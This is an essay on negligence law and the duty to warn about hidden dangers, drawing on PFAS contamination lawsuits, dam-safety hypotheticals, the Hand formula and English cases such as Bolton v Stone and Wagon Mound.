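The French manufacturer Saint-Gobain coated fabrics at a plant in Merrimack, New Hampshire, using a form of PFOA, one of the PFAS, or "forever chemicals", which do not readily break down in the environment. In early 2016 the company reported PFOA in the public water supply. Neighbours sued, alleging that it already knew the risk because its factory in Hoosick, New York, had contaminated the water there.

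In *Kevin Brown, et al. v. Saint-Gobain Performance Plastics Corp., et al* (2017), Saint-Gobain asked the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire to dismiss the claim that it had negligently failed to warn the plaintiffs. It argued that silence is an omission, so it owed no duty without a special relationship. Judge Laplante agreed that this was probably correct for an omission "standing alone". But the plaintiffs alleged that the company had released the PFOA and then failed to warn them about it. He was therefore inclined to apply the general rule that anyone who acts must take reasonable care to protect others from unreasonable risks arising from the act.

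Laplante was less sure that failure to warn could be a separate claim, because it rested on the same duty as the ordinary negligence claim. Abraham and Kendrick would presumably share his doubt. Laplante let both claims go ahead, but he was ruling on allegations that the plaintiffs had not yet proved.

A South Carolina case had already gone to a jury. In the 1970s William Groce, a former Hoechst Celanese chemist, ran a chemical reclamation business across the road from the company's plant. The company sent him hundreds of rusty, leaking barrels, and chemicals spilled onto the ground. In 1976 Hoechst Celanese bought the site and paved it as a car park. The contamination spread under the land next door, which developers bought in early 1989 to build houses. They stopped work when the company told them about the contamination.

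The jury awarded the developers $250,000, and the judge upheld the verdict in 1992. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Shockley v. Hoechst Celanese Corp* (1993), he held that the jury could find the company negligent on four grounds, including its failure to warn. He relied on section 370 of the Second Restatement. Under that section, a landowner who creates an artificial danger close to someone else's land, or lets one remain there, must take reasonable care to warn people on the neighbouring land who neither know nor should know of the danger. The judge also cited section 321, the forerunner of the continuing-risk rule.

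The jury awarded a single sum for all the claims, so nobody can tell how much of it depended on the missing warning. The facts also show how hard it can be to choose whom to warn. The developers were not neighbours before 1989, so the company could not have written to them. Only a warning to the previous owner, or a public notice, could have stopped them from buying the land.

A late warning can also breach the duty. OHS Insider's *Failure to Warn of and Investigate Migrating Pollution Costs Company* describes a company that took over responsibility for an air base in 1989, knowing that hydrocarbons had spread beyond it. A 2001 study confirmed hydrocarbons near a hotel, but the company did not tell the hotel's owner until July 2004. The court held that the company had failed to warn and to investigate in time. On this account, the company owed the duty because it was responsible for the site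 and knew about the danger, whether or not it had caused the original pollution.

Defendants have won where they neither caused the pollution nor had reason to suspect it. In *Avila v CNH America LLC* (2009), a federal district court in Nebraska rejected residents' negligence claim against the owner of a suspected source because they had no evidence that it had caused or permitted the release. Mondaq's *A case review of Sorbam v Litwack* reports that a claim against a former landowner in Ontario also failed, and that the appeal court agreed. The landowner had no reason to think that contamination on its land was reaching the plaintiff, since the groundwater appeared to flow the other way.

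Neither ruling excuses a firm that pollutes its neighbours' water and knows it. Another decision, reported in the Environmental Law Reporter (1996), held that a past owner owed no duty of care to later buyers of the polluted land. That ruling is easier to defend, because a buyer can inspect the land and bargain over the price, whereas a neighbour never agreed to take on the risk.

### One duty and thousands of claims

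Neighbours may be unable to sue together even if a polluter owes each of them a duty, but in December 2023 Judge Laplante allowed a class action over liability in the Merrimack case. NEPM's *Federal judge paves the way for PFAS class action suit against Saint-Gobain* (2024) reported that the class could include almost 9,000 households in Merrimack, 382 homes in Bedford and 1,200 homes with private wells.

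On 17 November 2026 a federal appeal court reversed much of that order. According to National Law Review's *First Circuit Narrows Certification of a PFAS-Related Class Action*, the judges agreed that the neighbours could prove duty and breach together, because that evidence concerned the company's conduct. But contamination varied between properties, and some of the PFOA might have come from elsewhere. Each owner therefore had to prove injury and causation separately, and the court ended the class action for negligence and failure to warn. It kept the class for trespass, because New Hampshire law treated the chemical's arrival on the land as a sufficient injury.

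The result makes sense for the loss the owners were claiming, which was a fall in property value that their experts estimated at about $578 million. An earlier warning would mostly have brought that loss forward, since buyers would have found out sooner. A warning mainly protects people's health, by letting them stop drinking the water. But New Hampshire's highest court held in 2023 that people who were not yet ill could not recover the cost of medical testing from a polluter.

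### DuPont and C8

DuPont used PFOA, also known as C8, to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. The plant released the chemical into the air and the Ohio River from the 1950s to the early 2000s, according to the C8 Science Panel's *The Science Panel*. The chemical reached drinking water through the ground.

DuPont knew that the water contained the chemical C8 long before most of the people drinking it did. In a 2004 enforcement case, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) alleged that DuPont had found C8 in public water supplies by the mid-1980s and knew by 1991 of levels above the company's own guideline for the community. In October 2000, customers of one local water district, Lubeck, received a note with their bills saying that the water contained low concentrations of C8.

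On 30 August 2001 residents of West Virginia and Ohio filed a class action on behalf of about 80,000 people. They alleged, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, that DuPont had failed to contain C8 or to warn them about its dangers. In 2002 tests found C8 in six water districts. EPA's *Order on Consent* (2002) then required DuPont to provide safe drinking water wherever C8 exceeded a screening level that regulators would set under a separate agreement with the state.

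The parties announced a settlement in September 2004, and a West Virginia judge approved it in February 2005. WaterWorld's *DuPont reaches settlement with C-8 class action group* (2004) cited an estimated cost to DuPont of $107 million to $343 million, while Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Dupont case* gives $405 million. DuPont agreed to install equipment to remove C8 from the water and to fund an independent study of its effects on health. Because the case settled, the judge never decided whether DuPont should have warned the residents.

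The settlement also led to research into how dangerous the chemical was. Between August 2005 and July 2006, a survey collected blood samples and medical information from about 69,000 people (Hill, Peterson, Carper, Bee & Deitzler, *The C8 Science Panel*). A panel of epidemiologists chosen jointly by the two sides then assessed whether C8 had a "probable link" to particular diseases. By 2012 it had found probable links to six conditions, including kidney cancer, testicular cancer and high blood pressure in pregnancy. DuPont had promised not to dispute that C8 could cause the diseases the panel linked to it, but each sick resident still had to show that C8 had caused her own illness. More than 3,500 people sued, and their claims settled for $670.7 million in 2017.

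If the EPA's allegations are right, a warning in the mid-1980s could have spared residents about fifteen years of unknowingly drinking contaminated water. A firm can disclose that a chemical is in the water even when it is unsure whether the chemical is harmful, which weakens what would be DuPont's best answer, that the panel's findings came much later.

### Hoosick Falls

In Hoosick Falls, New York, a resident named Michael Hickey, whose father had died of kidney cancer, sent tap water to a laboratory in 2014, and it found PFOA. Saint-Gobain, which owned the local factory, reported the contamination to the EPA the same year. Residents sued Saint-Gobain and Honeywell, whose predecessor had once run the factory, as well as two suppliers, 3M and DuPont.

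In Saint-Gobain and Honeywell's appeal, FindLaw lists claims for negligence, strict liability, trespass, nuisance and the cost of medical monitoring, but no separate claim for failure to warn. The residents had little need of one because they were suing over the release itself. They also had an advantage over the people of Merrimack, since New York law let them claim monitoring costs by alleging that PFOA had accumulated in their blood, even if they were not yet ill (Lowenstein Sandler, *Second Circuit Upholds Medical Monitoring Claim*, 2020).

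Saint-Gobain, Honeywell and 3M settled for about $65 million, which included money for ten years of medical monitoring. DuPont did not settle until July 2025, shortly before trial, when it agreed to pay $27 million. *Judge Gives $27M Settlement Final Nod In DuPont PFAS Case* (Capriel, 2026) reported the court's final approval in April 2026. According to Chemical Processing's *DuPont Settles Federal Class-Action Lawsuit Over Contaminated Drinking Water*, the residents' lawyers had planned to show the jury that DuPont was testing its own workers' blood by the 1970s. That would have been evidence of what DuPont, as the supplier, knew.

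The settlements in New York and West Virginia both paid for medical tests, but only the West Virginia settlement created a panel to establish which diseases the chemical caused. Neither produced a ruling on when the companies should have warned their neighbours.

### Bhopal and the 1986 Act

By then American law had added a different kind of duty to disclose chemical dangers. On the night of 2 December 1984, methyl isocyanate gas began escaping from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. A toxic release from a chemical plant in West Virginia soon followed. Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act on 17 October 1986. Until then, state and local authorities had dealt with the matter, according to the EPA's *EPCRA Statute, Regulations & Enforcement*.

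The Act requires firms to report the hazardous chemicals they keep, with their locations and quantities, and the public can see this information. According to *Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (1986)*, a firm must immediately tell the coordinator of the local emergency committee about an accidental release and later send further details. The Act also created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of chemical releases.

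A negligence claim could not replace the Act, which makes firms disclose hazards in advance. Someone who lives beside a tank that has never leaked has no injury to sue over, and if it does leak, damages come years after she needed to know how to escape. The Act also requires firms to send urgent notices to officials, so a firm does not have to find every household itself.

But the emergency reporting rule covers only listed substances, and for decades PFOA was not one of them. The EPA designated it a hazardous substance under the Superfund law in 2024, and a federal appeal court upheld the decision on 18 August 2026. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s Designation Of PFOA And PFOS* notes that releases above one pound can now trigger federal reporting. DuPont's discharges had ended about twenty years earlier, and they were part of the plant's routine operation, whereas the emergency rule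 was written with accidents in mind.

The common-law duty is not limited to a list of chemicals, so it can apply to a new one as soon as a firm has reason to know of the danger. But neither kind of duty did much to help the people around Washington Works during the pollution.

### Maps, measurements and bottled water

Once the warnings came, they were fairly easy to use, because the people at risk could be identified by their water supply. Hill, Peterson, Carper, Bee & Deitzler's *C8 Class Action Settlement Details* defines the West Virginia class as people who had drunk the water for at least a year from six named water districts or certain private wells. A water district could warn its customers by enclosing a notice with the bill.

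Laboratories could also measure PFOA in water, so officials could set a level above which people needed a new supply, and a household with its own well could find out whether the warning applied to it. NHDES's *Saint-Gobain Performance Plastics* reports that a single tap sample the company took inside its Merrimack plant in 2016 led the state to investigate. That undermines any excuse that a firm could not have known whom to warn. Nobody could map the contamination until testing began, and the firm was in the best position to begin it.

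Residents could then reduce the danger. New Hampshire told some of them not to drink or cook with their well water, and not to eat vegetables from gardens where people had used contaminated water. Saint-Gobain supplied bottled water. These measures reduced how much more PFOA residents took in, although they did not remove what was already in their bodies.

A suit on behalf of some 11 million people in Ohio shows why these conditions matter. Kevin Hardwick sued 3M and other companies over PFAS in his blood, asking for medical monitoring and a new science panel instead of damages. A laboratory could measure the chemicals, but nobody could tell which company's they were or which products or water supply they had come from, so a federal appeal court threw the case out. National Law Review's *Hardwick PFAS Case and Potential Class of 11 Million People Is Back* (2026) reports that a court in Ohio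 let a new version proceed in March 2026 and immediately sought the appeal court's view. Even if Hardwick wins, a letter telling 11 million people that they have PFAS in their blood would give them far less to act on than the note Lubeck's customers got with their water bills.

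## How likely and how certain a danger must be

A company that kept quiet about a danger will often say the danger was speculative. This can mean that harm was possible but very unlikely, as with a well-built dam that engineers expect to fail once in 100,000 years. It can also mean that nobody knew whether there was a danger at all, as DuPont could have argued about C8 in the 1980s.

The difference between an uncertain danger and an unlikely one matters because a test or study may settle whether a danger exists, while further research into a small risk may only confirm that it is small.

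### The Hand formula

The best-known account of how much care a risk requires comes from Judge Learned Hand in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), decided by the federal appeal court in New York. In January 1944 the Anna C, a barge loaded with flour, was moored at a Manhattan pier. A tug's crew carelessly rearranged the mooring lines, and the barge drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in its hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the evening before, so nobody noticed the leak and it sank.

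In United States v. Carroll Towing Co. (1947), the court had to decide whether a barge's owner should bear part of the loss from its sinking because the bargee was away. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty to guard against a barge breaking loose depends on the probability that it will do so (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L. The harbour was crowded with wartime traffic, and the bargee had been away for 21 hours without an excuse. The court held that he should have been aboard during the working hours of daylight, so the owner recovered only two-thirds of the loss.

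Hand spoke of duty, but his formula tests what lawyers now usually call breach, since it asks whether a particular precaution was worth taking.

A risk can be too small to justify removing it but large enough to justify warning people about it. Suppose a dam has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing each year, and a failure would kill all 20,000 people who live below it. The expected loss is 0.2 deaths a year, although there is about a 99.9 per cent chance that the dam will kill nobody in the next century. If a court valued each life at $10 million, the expected loss would be $2 million a year. Under Hand's formula, rebuilding the dam at a cost of $5 million a year would not be worthwhile, but spending $100,000 a year on sirens and evacuation maps would be if they saved more than one resident in twenty when the dam failed.

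Suppose engineers see a 1 per cent chance that a second dam has a hidden flaw. With the flaw, the dam would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year; without it, the dam is practically safe. The overall chance of failure is again 1 in 100,000 a year, and the expected loss is again 0.2 deaths. But an inspection would be much more useful here. It would probably find nothing, but if it found the flaw, the owner would learn that the expected loss was 20 deaths a year. A court can account for this under Hand's formula by treating the inspection as one of the precautions, but a court that looked only at the average might overlook it.

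### Cricket balls and burning oil

English courts have been more willing to say that some risks are too small to matter. On 9 August 1947 a batsman at a cricket ground in Cheetham, near Manchester, hit a ball over the fence. It travelled nearly 100 yards and struck Bessie Stone, who was standing in the road outside her house. According to a later judgment, players had hit balls over the fence about six times in the previous 28 years.

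The House of Lords held in *Bolton v Stone* (1951) that the club was not negligent. Lord Porter accepted that the club could foresee a ball leaving the ground and hitting someone, but he said that a remote possibility of injury was not enough, because otherwise nobody could safely drive a car. Lord Reid thought the case close to the borderline and would have decided it differently if the risk had been anything more than extremely small. He considered both the chance that a ball would hit someone and how badly it might hurt them. But according to Casebriefs, a website for law students, he thought it wrong to consider how difficult the precautions would be, which Hand's formula always takes into account.

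Lord Reid returned to the subject fifteen years later in the Privy Council's *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)* (1966). Engineers on the ship Wagon Mound had carelessly spilled a large amount of furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. It drifted to a wharf where men were welding, and about two days later it caught fire and damaged two ships under repair. The trial judge found that the ship's officers would have regarded a fire as possible, but only in very exceptional circumstances, and concluded that the fire was not reasonably foreseeable.

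The Privy Council disagreed, holding that a reasonable person can ignore a fantastic or far-fetched risk but needs a valid reason to ignore a real one, even if it is small. The expense of removing the risk might be such a reason. The engineers had none, because spilling the oil was illegal and wasted money, and they could easily have stopped it. Lord Reid explained that in *Bolton* the risk was real but so small that a reasonable man would have thought it right to do nothing about it. He added that the result would probably have been different if the game had been unlawful.

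A real but small risk therefore has to be weighed against the trouble of avoiding it, much as Hand suggested. Lawyers disagree about larger risks. In *The refreshing SCC*, a message to an email list of private-law scholars, Wright (2008) reads the two cases as making it negligent to expose others to a substantial risk, whatever the precautions would cost. He adds his own exception for risks that benefit the people who bear them. *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing*, an article on English negligence law, treats a similar rule as one of several that could plausibly be the prevailing English approach.

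The disagreement makes little difference to most duties to warn, because a warning is usually cheap. The owner of the first dam could not safely rely on *Bolton*. A failure every 100,000 years is less likely than a cricket ball hitting someone in a quiet road, but it could kill 20,000 people, and the owner could give the people at risk evacuation maps at little cost.

### When the evidence is partial

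Under section 18 of the Third Restatement, a failure to warn can be negligent only if the person knows or has reason to know of a risk. The person does not need to know that harm will follow, or even that it is more likely than not. The owner of the second dam knows of a risk if he has an engineer's report that the flaw may be there, even if he does not know whether it exists. The managers in the German leather-spray case never learned which ingredient was making their customers ill, but they knew enough from the reports of injuries to act.

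The Privy Council applied a more demanding standard than "reason to know". It asked what the ship's engineer ought to have known, given the knowledge and experience expected of someone in his job. He ought to have known that furnace oil could catch fire on water, and probably that this had happened before. Under section 18, a claimant would have to show that the facts the engineer already had pointed to the danger. That is harder to prove, and it could favour a firm that avoids finding things out. But reasonable care can also require an investigation, and a court held that the company responsible for the air base had been too slow to look into the spreading pollution.

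An assurance that there is no danger may also rest on partial evidence. The wharf's manager saw the thick oil on the water and stopped the welding, but restarted it after the manager of the wharf where the ship had taken on the oil assured him that it was safe. The fire broke out two days later. The wharf's owners had sued first, in *Wagon Mound (No 1)*, and lost because the judge found that the ship's engineers could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn. Lord Reid thought the owners had been in a difficult position. If they had proved that the engineers should have foreseen a fire, their opponents could have replied that the wharf's manager should have foreseen it too, which would have defeated the claim under the law of New South Wales at the time.

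The courts treated the same fire as unforeseeable in one case and as the result of a real risk in the other. A finding that nobody could have known of a danger may depend as much on the evidence the parties chose to present as on what was known at the time.

### False alarms and needless warnings

The burden of a warning includes what people give up by obeying it. In November 1978 officials told residents of part of Jackson Township, New Jersey, not to drink their well water. For almost two years families used water from barrels that weighed more than 100 pounds when full. One woman with arthritis carried her water up nine steps, a pot at a time. The warning was justified because tests had found toxic chemicals in the wells. If the tests had been wrong, the residents would have gone through this for nothing.

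The risk of a false alarm affects what a warning should say as well as whether to give one. A notice that a chemical of unknown effect is in the water requires less certainty than an instruction to stop using the supply. The dam's owner can justify handing out evacuation maps on evidence that would not justify evacuating 20,000 people. After repeated false alarms, residents may also begin to ignore the sirens.

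Courts can also reject a claim because a warning would have been unnecessary. In 2014 a cricket ball hit Phoebe Lewis in the eye on a path in Battersea Park, London. A trial judge awarded her £16,911.84, mainly because the council had not warned her about the match, the hard ball and how close the boundary was to the path. Mr Justice Stewart reversed the decision in the High Court (*Lewis v Wandsworth London Borough Council*, 2020). Anyone on the path could see the men playing cricket, and a reasonable person would assume that they were using a hard ball. He also doubted that someone who had failed to notice a cricket match would have noticed a sign about it.

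Stewart was surely right on those facts, but the case is little help to someone who stays silent about a hidden danger. Miss Lewis could see the cricketers, whereas the residents of Jackson Township could not see the chemicals in their water.

### People exposed but not yet ill

After drinking contaminated well water for up to six years, 339 residents sued the township over the landfill that had polluted it. Tests had found twelve chemicals in the wells, four of them known to cause cancer. None of the residents claimed that the water had made them ill. They wanted compensation for their increased risk of disease and for the cost of annual medical examinations to detect it early.

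The residents' expert could not say how much their risk had increased. A New Jersey appeal court therefore refused their claims for the increased risk and for the cost of medical examinations, since the increase might be "so microscopically small as to be meaningless". In *Ayers v. Township of Jackson* (1987), the Supreme Court of New Jersey also refused the claim for increased risk, but it restored the jury's award of $8,204,500 for the examinations, or about $24,000 per resident. It added that anyone who later became ill could sue again, and that the time limit would not begin until they discovered the illness and had reason to think that somebody else was responsible.

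The two rulings can be reconciled. To compensate the residents for the risk itself, a jury would have had to guess how likely each of them was to become ill and what the illness would cost. The examinations had a price, and the expert testified that the residents already needed them. In *Roger Mauro and Lois Mauro* (1989), a later toxic-exposure case, the Supreme Court of New Jersey described its ruling in *Ayers* as refusing compensation for an "unquantified" increase in risk, which suggests that the problem was uncertainty about the size of the increase.

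Other courts refuse to award even the cost of medical examinations to people who are not yet ill. In *Metro-North Commuter Railroad v. Buckley*, the US Supreme Court rejected such a claim over asbestos exposure. Schachtman Law's *American Law Institute* (2021), a blog post critical of monitoring claims, argues that the fear of unlimited and unpredictable liability was reason enough for that decision. Schwartz and Appel (2024), writing about a draft Restatement, quote Kentucky's highest court in *Wood v. Wyeth-Ayerst Laboratories* (2002): "With no injury there can be no cause of action". New Hampshire's highest court ruled similarly in the PFOA litigation, although New York law is more generous to claimants.

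Unlimited liability is less of a worry in claims for medical examinations than in the cases about lost income, because an examination has a fairly predictable cost and a court can limit claims to people with significant exposure to a toxic chemical. But many people have some toxic chemical in their blood, so allowing claims for trivial exposures could use up money that people who later become seriously ill will need.

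The American Law Institute has recently taken a position on medical monitoring. A rule proposed to its members in May 2023 would have made a defendant pay for monitoring "even absent manifestation of present bodily harm", according to the Federalist Society's *ALI to Vote on No-Injury Medical Monitoring Proposal*. One condition was a significantly increased risk. The members discussed the subject but did not vote on it, Bexis (2023) reported on a blog for lawyers who defend drug companies. In May 2025 they approved the completed volume, which covers monitoring, according to the American Law Institute's *Torts* (2025). Until the official text appears, courts may cite the approved drafts as the Institute's position.

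Critics complain that the Institute chose a side instead of restating settled law. Its drafters listed sixteen states and the District of Columbia as allowing or appearing to allow monitoring claims without a present injury, which they called a slim majority of the places that had taken a clear position. *American Law Institute Risks Overstepping Boundaries with Proposed Restatements*, published by the American Tort Reform Association, which lobbies to restrict lawsuits, says that about a third of states allow such claims and at least as many reject them. The two sides roughly agree on how many states allow the claims and disagree mainly about how many refuse them, and neither count shows a national consensus.

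### Why a duty can come before damages

The evidence in Jackson Township was too weak to support damages for the risk of disease, but strong enough to justify telling people to stop drinking the water. A warning helps only if it comes before the harm, so a duty to warn cannot depend on someone having already become ill. A court must judge the duty by what the defendant had reason to know at the time.

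Damages, by contrast, are meant to compensate people for their losses. Suppose a chemical gives each of 1,000 people a 1 per cent chance of a disease that would cost them $1 million. If a court paid everyone $10,000 for the risk, it would award $10 million in total. About ten people would become ill, having received 1 per cent of their loss, and the rest would have been paid for a disease they never had. If the court waited until people became ill, it could compensate those ten in full for the same total.

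Waiting is a problem because cancer can take decades to appear. By then witnesses may have died, the company may have gone out of business, and it may be impossible to prove what caused the disease. A company that might have to pay only much later also has less reason to warn anyone now. Monitoring awards partly address these problems.

The two rules can coexist, as they do in Kentucky. Its courts refuse to compensate people who have only been exposed to a danger, but in 2026 they allowed a claim over Vickie Williams's death from asbestos that her father had carried home. The firms' alleged duty of care dated from the years when she was breathing the dust, even though she could not have sued until she became ill.

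### When the possible loss is enormous

Hand's formula is troubling because it can justify almost any precaution against a large enough loss, however unlikely. A one-in-a-billion annual chance of killing eight billion people has an expected loss of eight deaths a year, forty times that of the dam. On this reasoning, anyone who could imagine a way for their work to destroy humanity would have to warn everyone.

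The courts have not gone that far. *Wagon Mound (No 2)* allows a reasonable person to disregard a far-fetched risk, and nothing in the judgment suggests that a risk becomes less far-fetched because the possible harm is worse. The seriousness of the harm still matters once a risk is real. In *Lewis*, Stewart quoted a leading textbook, *Clerk & Lindsell on Torts*, which warns that *Bolton* does not make it reasonable to ignore every unlikely event, because a court must also consider the severity of the harm and the cost of precautions.

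One reason for this limit is that people cannot estimate very small probabilities reliably without evidence. Engineers can base an estimate on a dam's design, its condition and the history of similar dams. Someone who only imagines a disaster can't reliably tell whether its chance is one in a million or one in a trillion, and the expected harm in Hand's formula would differ by a factor of a million between the two. Experts' estimates of the risk from AI raise a similar difficulty. The true risk could be higher than the estimate, so the uncertainty does not show that the danger is small.

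Precautions can also have unlikely but disastrous consequences. Emptying a reservoir might cause a drought, and warning the public about a dangerous technology might encourage somebody to build it. If every imaginable chance of catastrophe counted, these would too, and using the formula would mean comparing one guess with another. People would also receive so many warnings that they could not tell which to take seriously.

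These are good objections to treating any probability as sufficient, but they do not justify ignoring a small probability that rests on evidence. The dam's owner has a figure from engineers and can cheaply warn the people below. A duty to warn therefore seems better based on a credible reason to think the danger exists than on a minimum probability. The greater the possible loss, the less likely the danger needs to be, provided that its likelihood is more than a guess.

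## When a warning cannot help the people endangered

Someone with good evidence of a danger may still doubt that a warning would help, because the people at risk already know about the danger, would ignore the warning or could not escape. If he is sued for negligence, he may deny breach by arguing that a careful person would have seen no use in a warning. Or he may accept that he should have given one but deny causation, arguing that the claimant would have suffered the same harm anyway. Courts judge breach by what the defendant had reason to know at the time and causation by what would actually have happened, so a defendant who was careless in keeping quiet may still not be liable.

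### Silence and reasonable care

In *Domagala v. Rolland* (2011), the Minnesota Supreme Court treated a warning as one of several ways of taking care. Eric Rolland was using a small loader to landscape the garden of Bradley Domagala, a relative by marriage. When a rock jammed one of the two levers that released the loader's bucket, Rolland released the other and shook the bucket, which now hung from a single pin. Domagala walked over, pulled out the rock and lifted the jammed lever. The bucket fell on his foot, and he lost three toes.

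The trial judge told the jury that Rolland had no duty to warn, because the two men had no special relationship. The jurors asked whether this meant that he had no obligation to try to keep Domagala away from the machine. The judge referred them back to his instructions, and they found for Rolland. The state's supreme court ordered a new trial. The court reasoned that Rolland had created a foreseeable danger, so he owed reasonable care, and a jury could decide that reasonable care included a warning. It did not need section 321 of the Second Restatement for this and declined to adopt the section.

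The decision also helps defendants, because someone whose duty comes from creating the danger can argue that he reduced the risk in another way. By contrast, if a special relationship creates a specific duty to warn, silence can be a breach in itself. The court cited its earlier ruling that two drivers who had left a hazard on a highway had "either to remove the hazard or give adequate warning to others". A golfer with a caddy in range likewise had to call out or wait.

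A defendant who did nothing is in a weaker position, since under section 18 of the Third Restatement it is enough that a warning *might* have helped. *Risk-Utility Analysis in the Failure to Warn Context* (Rheingold and Feinglass, 1997) points out that even a marginal warning costs very little.

### Whether a warning would have changed anything

In *Coates v. United States* (1985), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of Illinois separated useful precautions from useless ones after a single accident. Early on 15 July 1982 the Lawn Lake Dam failed in Rocky Mountain National Park, Colorado, and water ran down the mountain towards a smaller dam above a campsite. A ranger reached the campsite at 6.50 and advised some of the campers to leave, but he did not mention a dam or a flood, and he told some of them that they had at least an hour. Terry Coates heard only second-hand that people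 should leave. He photographed the rising water while his wife packed. At about 7.40 the smaller dam gave way, and Coates drowned. His wife and children reached high ground.

Judge Mihm held that the government's failure to inspect the upper dam had not caused the death. Water had probably eroded the dam so quickly that only an inspection within a few hours of the collapse could have found the fault. But he found that the inadequate warning and the lack of an emergency plan were causes. The government ran the campsite and did not own the dam, so its duty came from its relationship with paying campers. Coates had stayed to take pictures, and the judge found him 40 per cent at fault and reduced the damages from $800,000 to $480,000.

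Sometimes a missing warning would clearly have made no difference. Recreation Law describes a claim by a man of about 275 pounds who was hurt at a trampoline park that had not posted a plate stating the maximum weight. Manufacturers generally had to design trampolines for people of 300 pounds, so he would not have learned from the plate that he was too heavy.

It is usually harder to tell whether a warning would have helped, because nobody can test what a person would have done with information he never received, whereas an engineer can test whether a stronger part would have held. *The Heeding Presumption In South Carolina* therefore calls causation substantially more difficult to prove in warning cases than in other product claims. Some states ease this difficulty by accepting the heeding presumption, under which a court assumes that the claimant would have followed an adequate warning,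 and the defendant has to produce evidence that he would not have.

The heeding presumption developed from a comment in the Second Restatement that was written to protect sellers. Under the comment, a seller who gives a warning "may reasonably assume that it will be read and heeded", as Winston & Strawn's *The Heeding Presumption's Evolving Role in Pharma Suits* notes. Courts then used the same assumption to help people who had received no warning. New Jersey's highest court adopted the presumption on policy grounds in 1993, in an asbestos case described in PastPaperHero's *Coffman v. Keene Corp*. The manufacturer had argued there was no proof that Coffman would have followed any warning.

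One reason for the heeding presumption, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2006), is to avoid speculative and self-serving testimony about what the claimant would have done. Geistfeld, in *Inadequate Product Warnings and Causation*, adds that sellers will have too little incentive to warn about unavoidable risks unless courts presume causation. He wrote in the 1990s that most courts did. JD Supra's *50-State Heeding Presumption Survey* counts only sixteen states that expressly recognise the presumption.

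Other courts leave the burden on the claimant. The Nevada Supreme Court refused the presumption in 2009, in a case over a smoker's death, and recognised that the claim would probably fail without it. Alabama requires substantial evidence that the claimant would have read and followed the warning and that it would have prevented the accident, according to Bexis. He also notes that the drafters of the Third Restatement's volume on products called the old comment "unfortunate". Two of the reporters on that volume, Henderson and Twerski, later proposed requiring claimants to put forward a "reasonable alternative warning", according to Jotwell. A court could then at least ask whether particular words would have changed anything.

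The presumption is most convincing when the danger is immediate and ignoring it could be fatal. The Association of State Dam Safety Officials describes a dam failure in which more than 30,000 people evacuated and 11 died, ten of whom had been warned. Some people stay, but most leave. Judges can make the same inference without a formal presumption, as the English Court of Appeal did when it found that Woodcock would have stayed indoors. The inference is less safe for cigarettes, because many smokers continue after reading the warnings on the packet.

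The presumption that people would have obeyed a warning comes from product law, so a stranger suing over something other than a product cannot count on it. It also does little for people who had no way out, because a defendant can still prove that obeying would not have saved them.

### What a warning can achieve

Tort law most readily recognises warnings that let people avoid the danger, such as a flare at the top of an icy hill. It also recognises warnings that come after exposure but in time for treatment. For example, a doctor who has fitted a dangerous contraceptive device can warn the patient so that she can have it removed. The medical examinations in *Ayers* served a similar purpose.

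A warning can also let people prepare. In *Coates* the judge held that the government had a duty to plan for emergencies, and that its failure to plan helped cause the death. Courts would probably be less receptive to a claimant who had lost only the chance to buy flood insurance or put his affairs in order. Section 39 covers only physical harm, and insurance would not have prevented the flood damage to his house.

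Often the most useful person to tell is someone other than the potential victim. Levesque and Barnes needed to call the fire brigade. A drug company usually warns the prescribing doctor, and the patient's claim fails if the doctor would have chosen the same treatment anyway. According to the American Law Institute, the Utah Supreme Court held in a case about a boat passenger that whether a manufacturer must warn the user directly or may rely on an intermediary depends on what is reasonable in the circumstances. Sometimes a firm cannot reach the users itself. Quimbee's *Great Northern Insurance Co. v. Honeywell International, Inc* concerns a maker of motors that could set household ventilators on fire. The maker had no access to the ventilator company's sales records.

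Warnings have a political use too, because residents who learn of a danger can press officials or the owner to remove it. The leading tort cases do not seem to rest on this function, and causation would be an obstacle. A claimant would have to show that her neighbours would have campaigned, that the campaign would have succeeded and that the repairs would have finished in time. The heeding presumption concerns only what she would have done, so it would not help her show that a government or a company would have listened. Pressure from residents might have failed at the Edenville dam in Michigan, for example. According to the Troutman Energy Report, the federal regulator had been raising concerns with the dam's owners, including about its spillway, for over 15 years before the dam failed in 2020 and officials ordered about 10,000 people to evacuate.

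A remote chance of political success is therefore a weak basis for damages, but it can still be a good reason to require disclosure. The 1986 right-to-know Act does not require anyone to prove what they would do with the information.

### A valley with one road out

Suppose 2,400 people live in a valley below a dam that engineers have just found to be failing. The residents have 1,000 cars, and the only road out can carry 500 cars an hour. The owner can make the dam safe by lowering the reservoir four metres, at a rate of one metre a day. The owner's duty depends on how soon a flood would reach the houses.

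With a week's notice, he should begin lowering the water at once, since that would remove the danger on the fourth day. He should also tell the residents and the authorities, because the dam could fail sooner than estimated. If he lowered the water without telling anyone and nobody was harmed, nobody would have a claim for injury. But if the dam failed on the second day, his plan to finish by the fourth would hardly excuse his silence.

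With a day's notice, the water would fall by only a metre. But the residents can leave the valley by road in two hours, so an urgent warning could save almost everyone.

With an hour's notice, at most half the cars can leave. If everyone set out together, the queue might trap people on the lowest stretch of road. The police can reserve the road for those who cannot walk and send others up the hillside, but the owner has no such power. His most useful call is therefore to the emergency services, although he should also sound a siren if he has one. This division of work is common. In the Association of State Dam Safety Officials' *Emergency Action Planning*, the owner identifies the emergency, sends the first notifications and carries out repairs, while local officials warn the public.

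In ten minutes, the road could carry about 80 cars, and opening the outlets would lower the reservoir by less than a centimetre. A siren or telephone call could still help people who live near the slopes, provided they already knew where to go.

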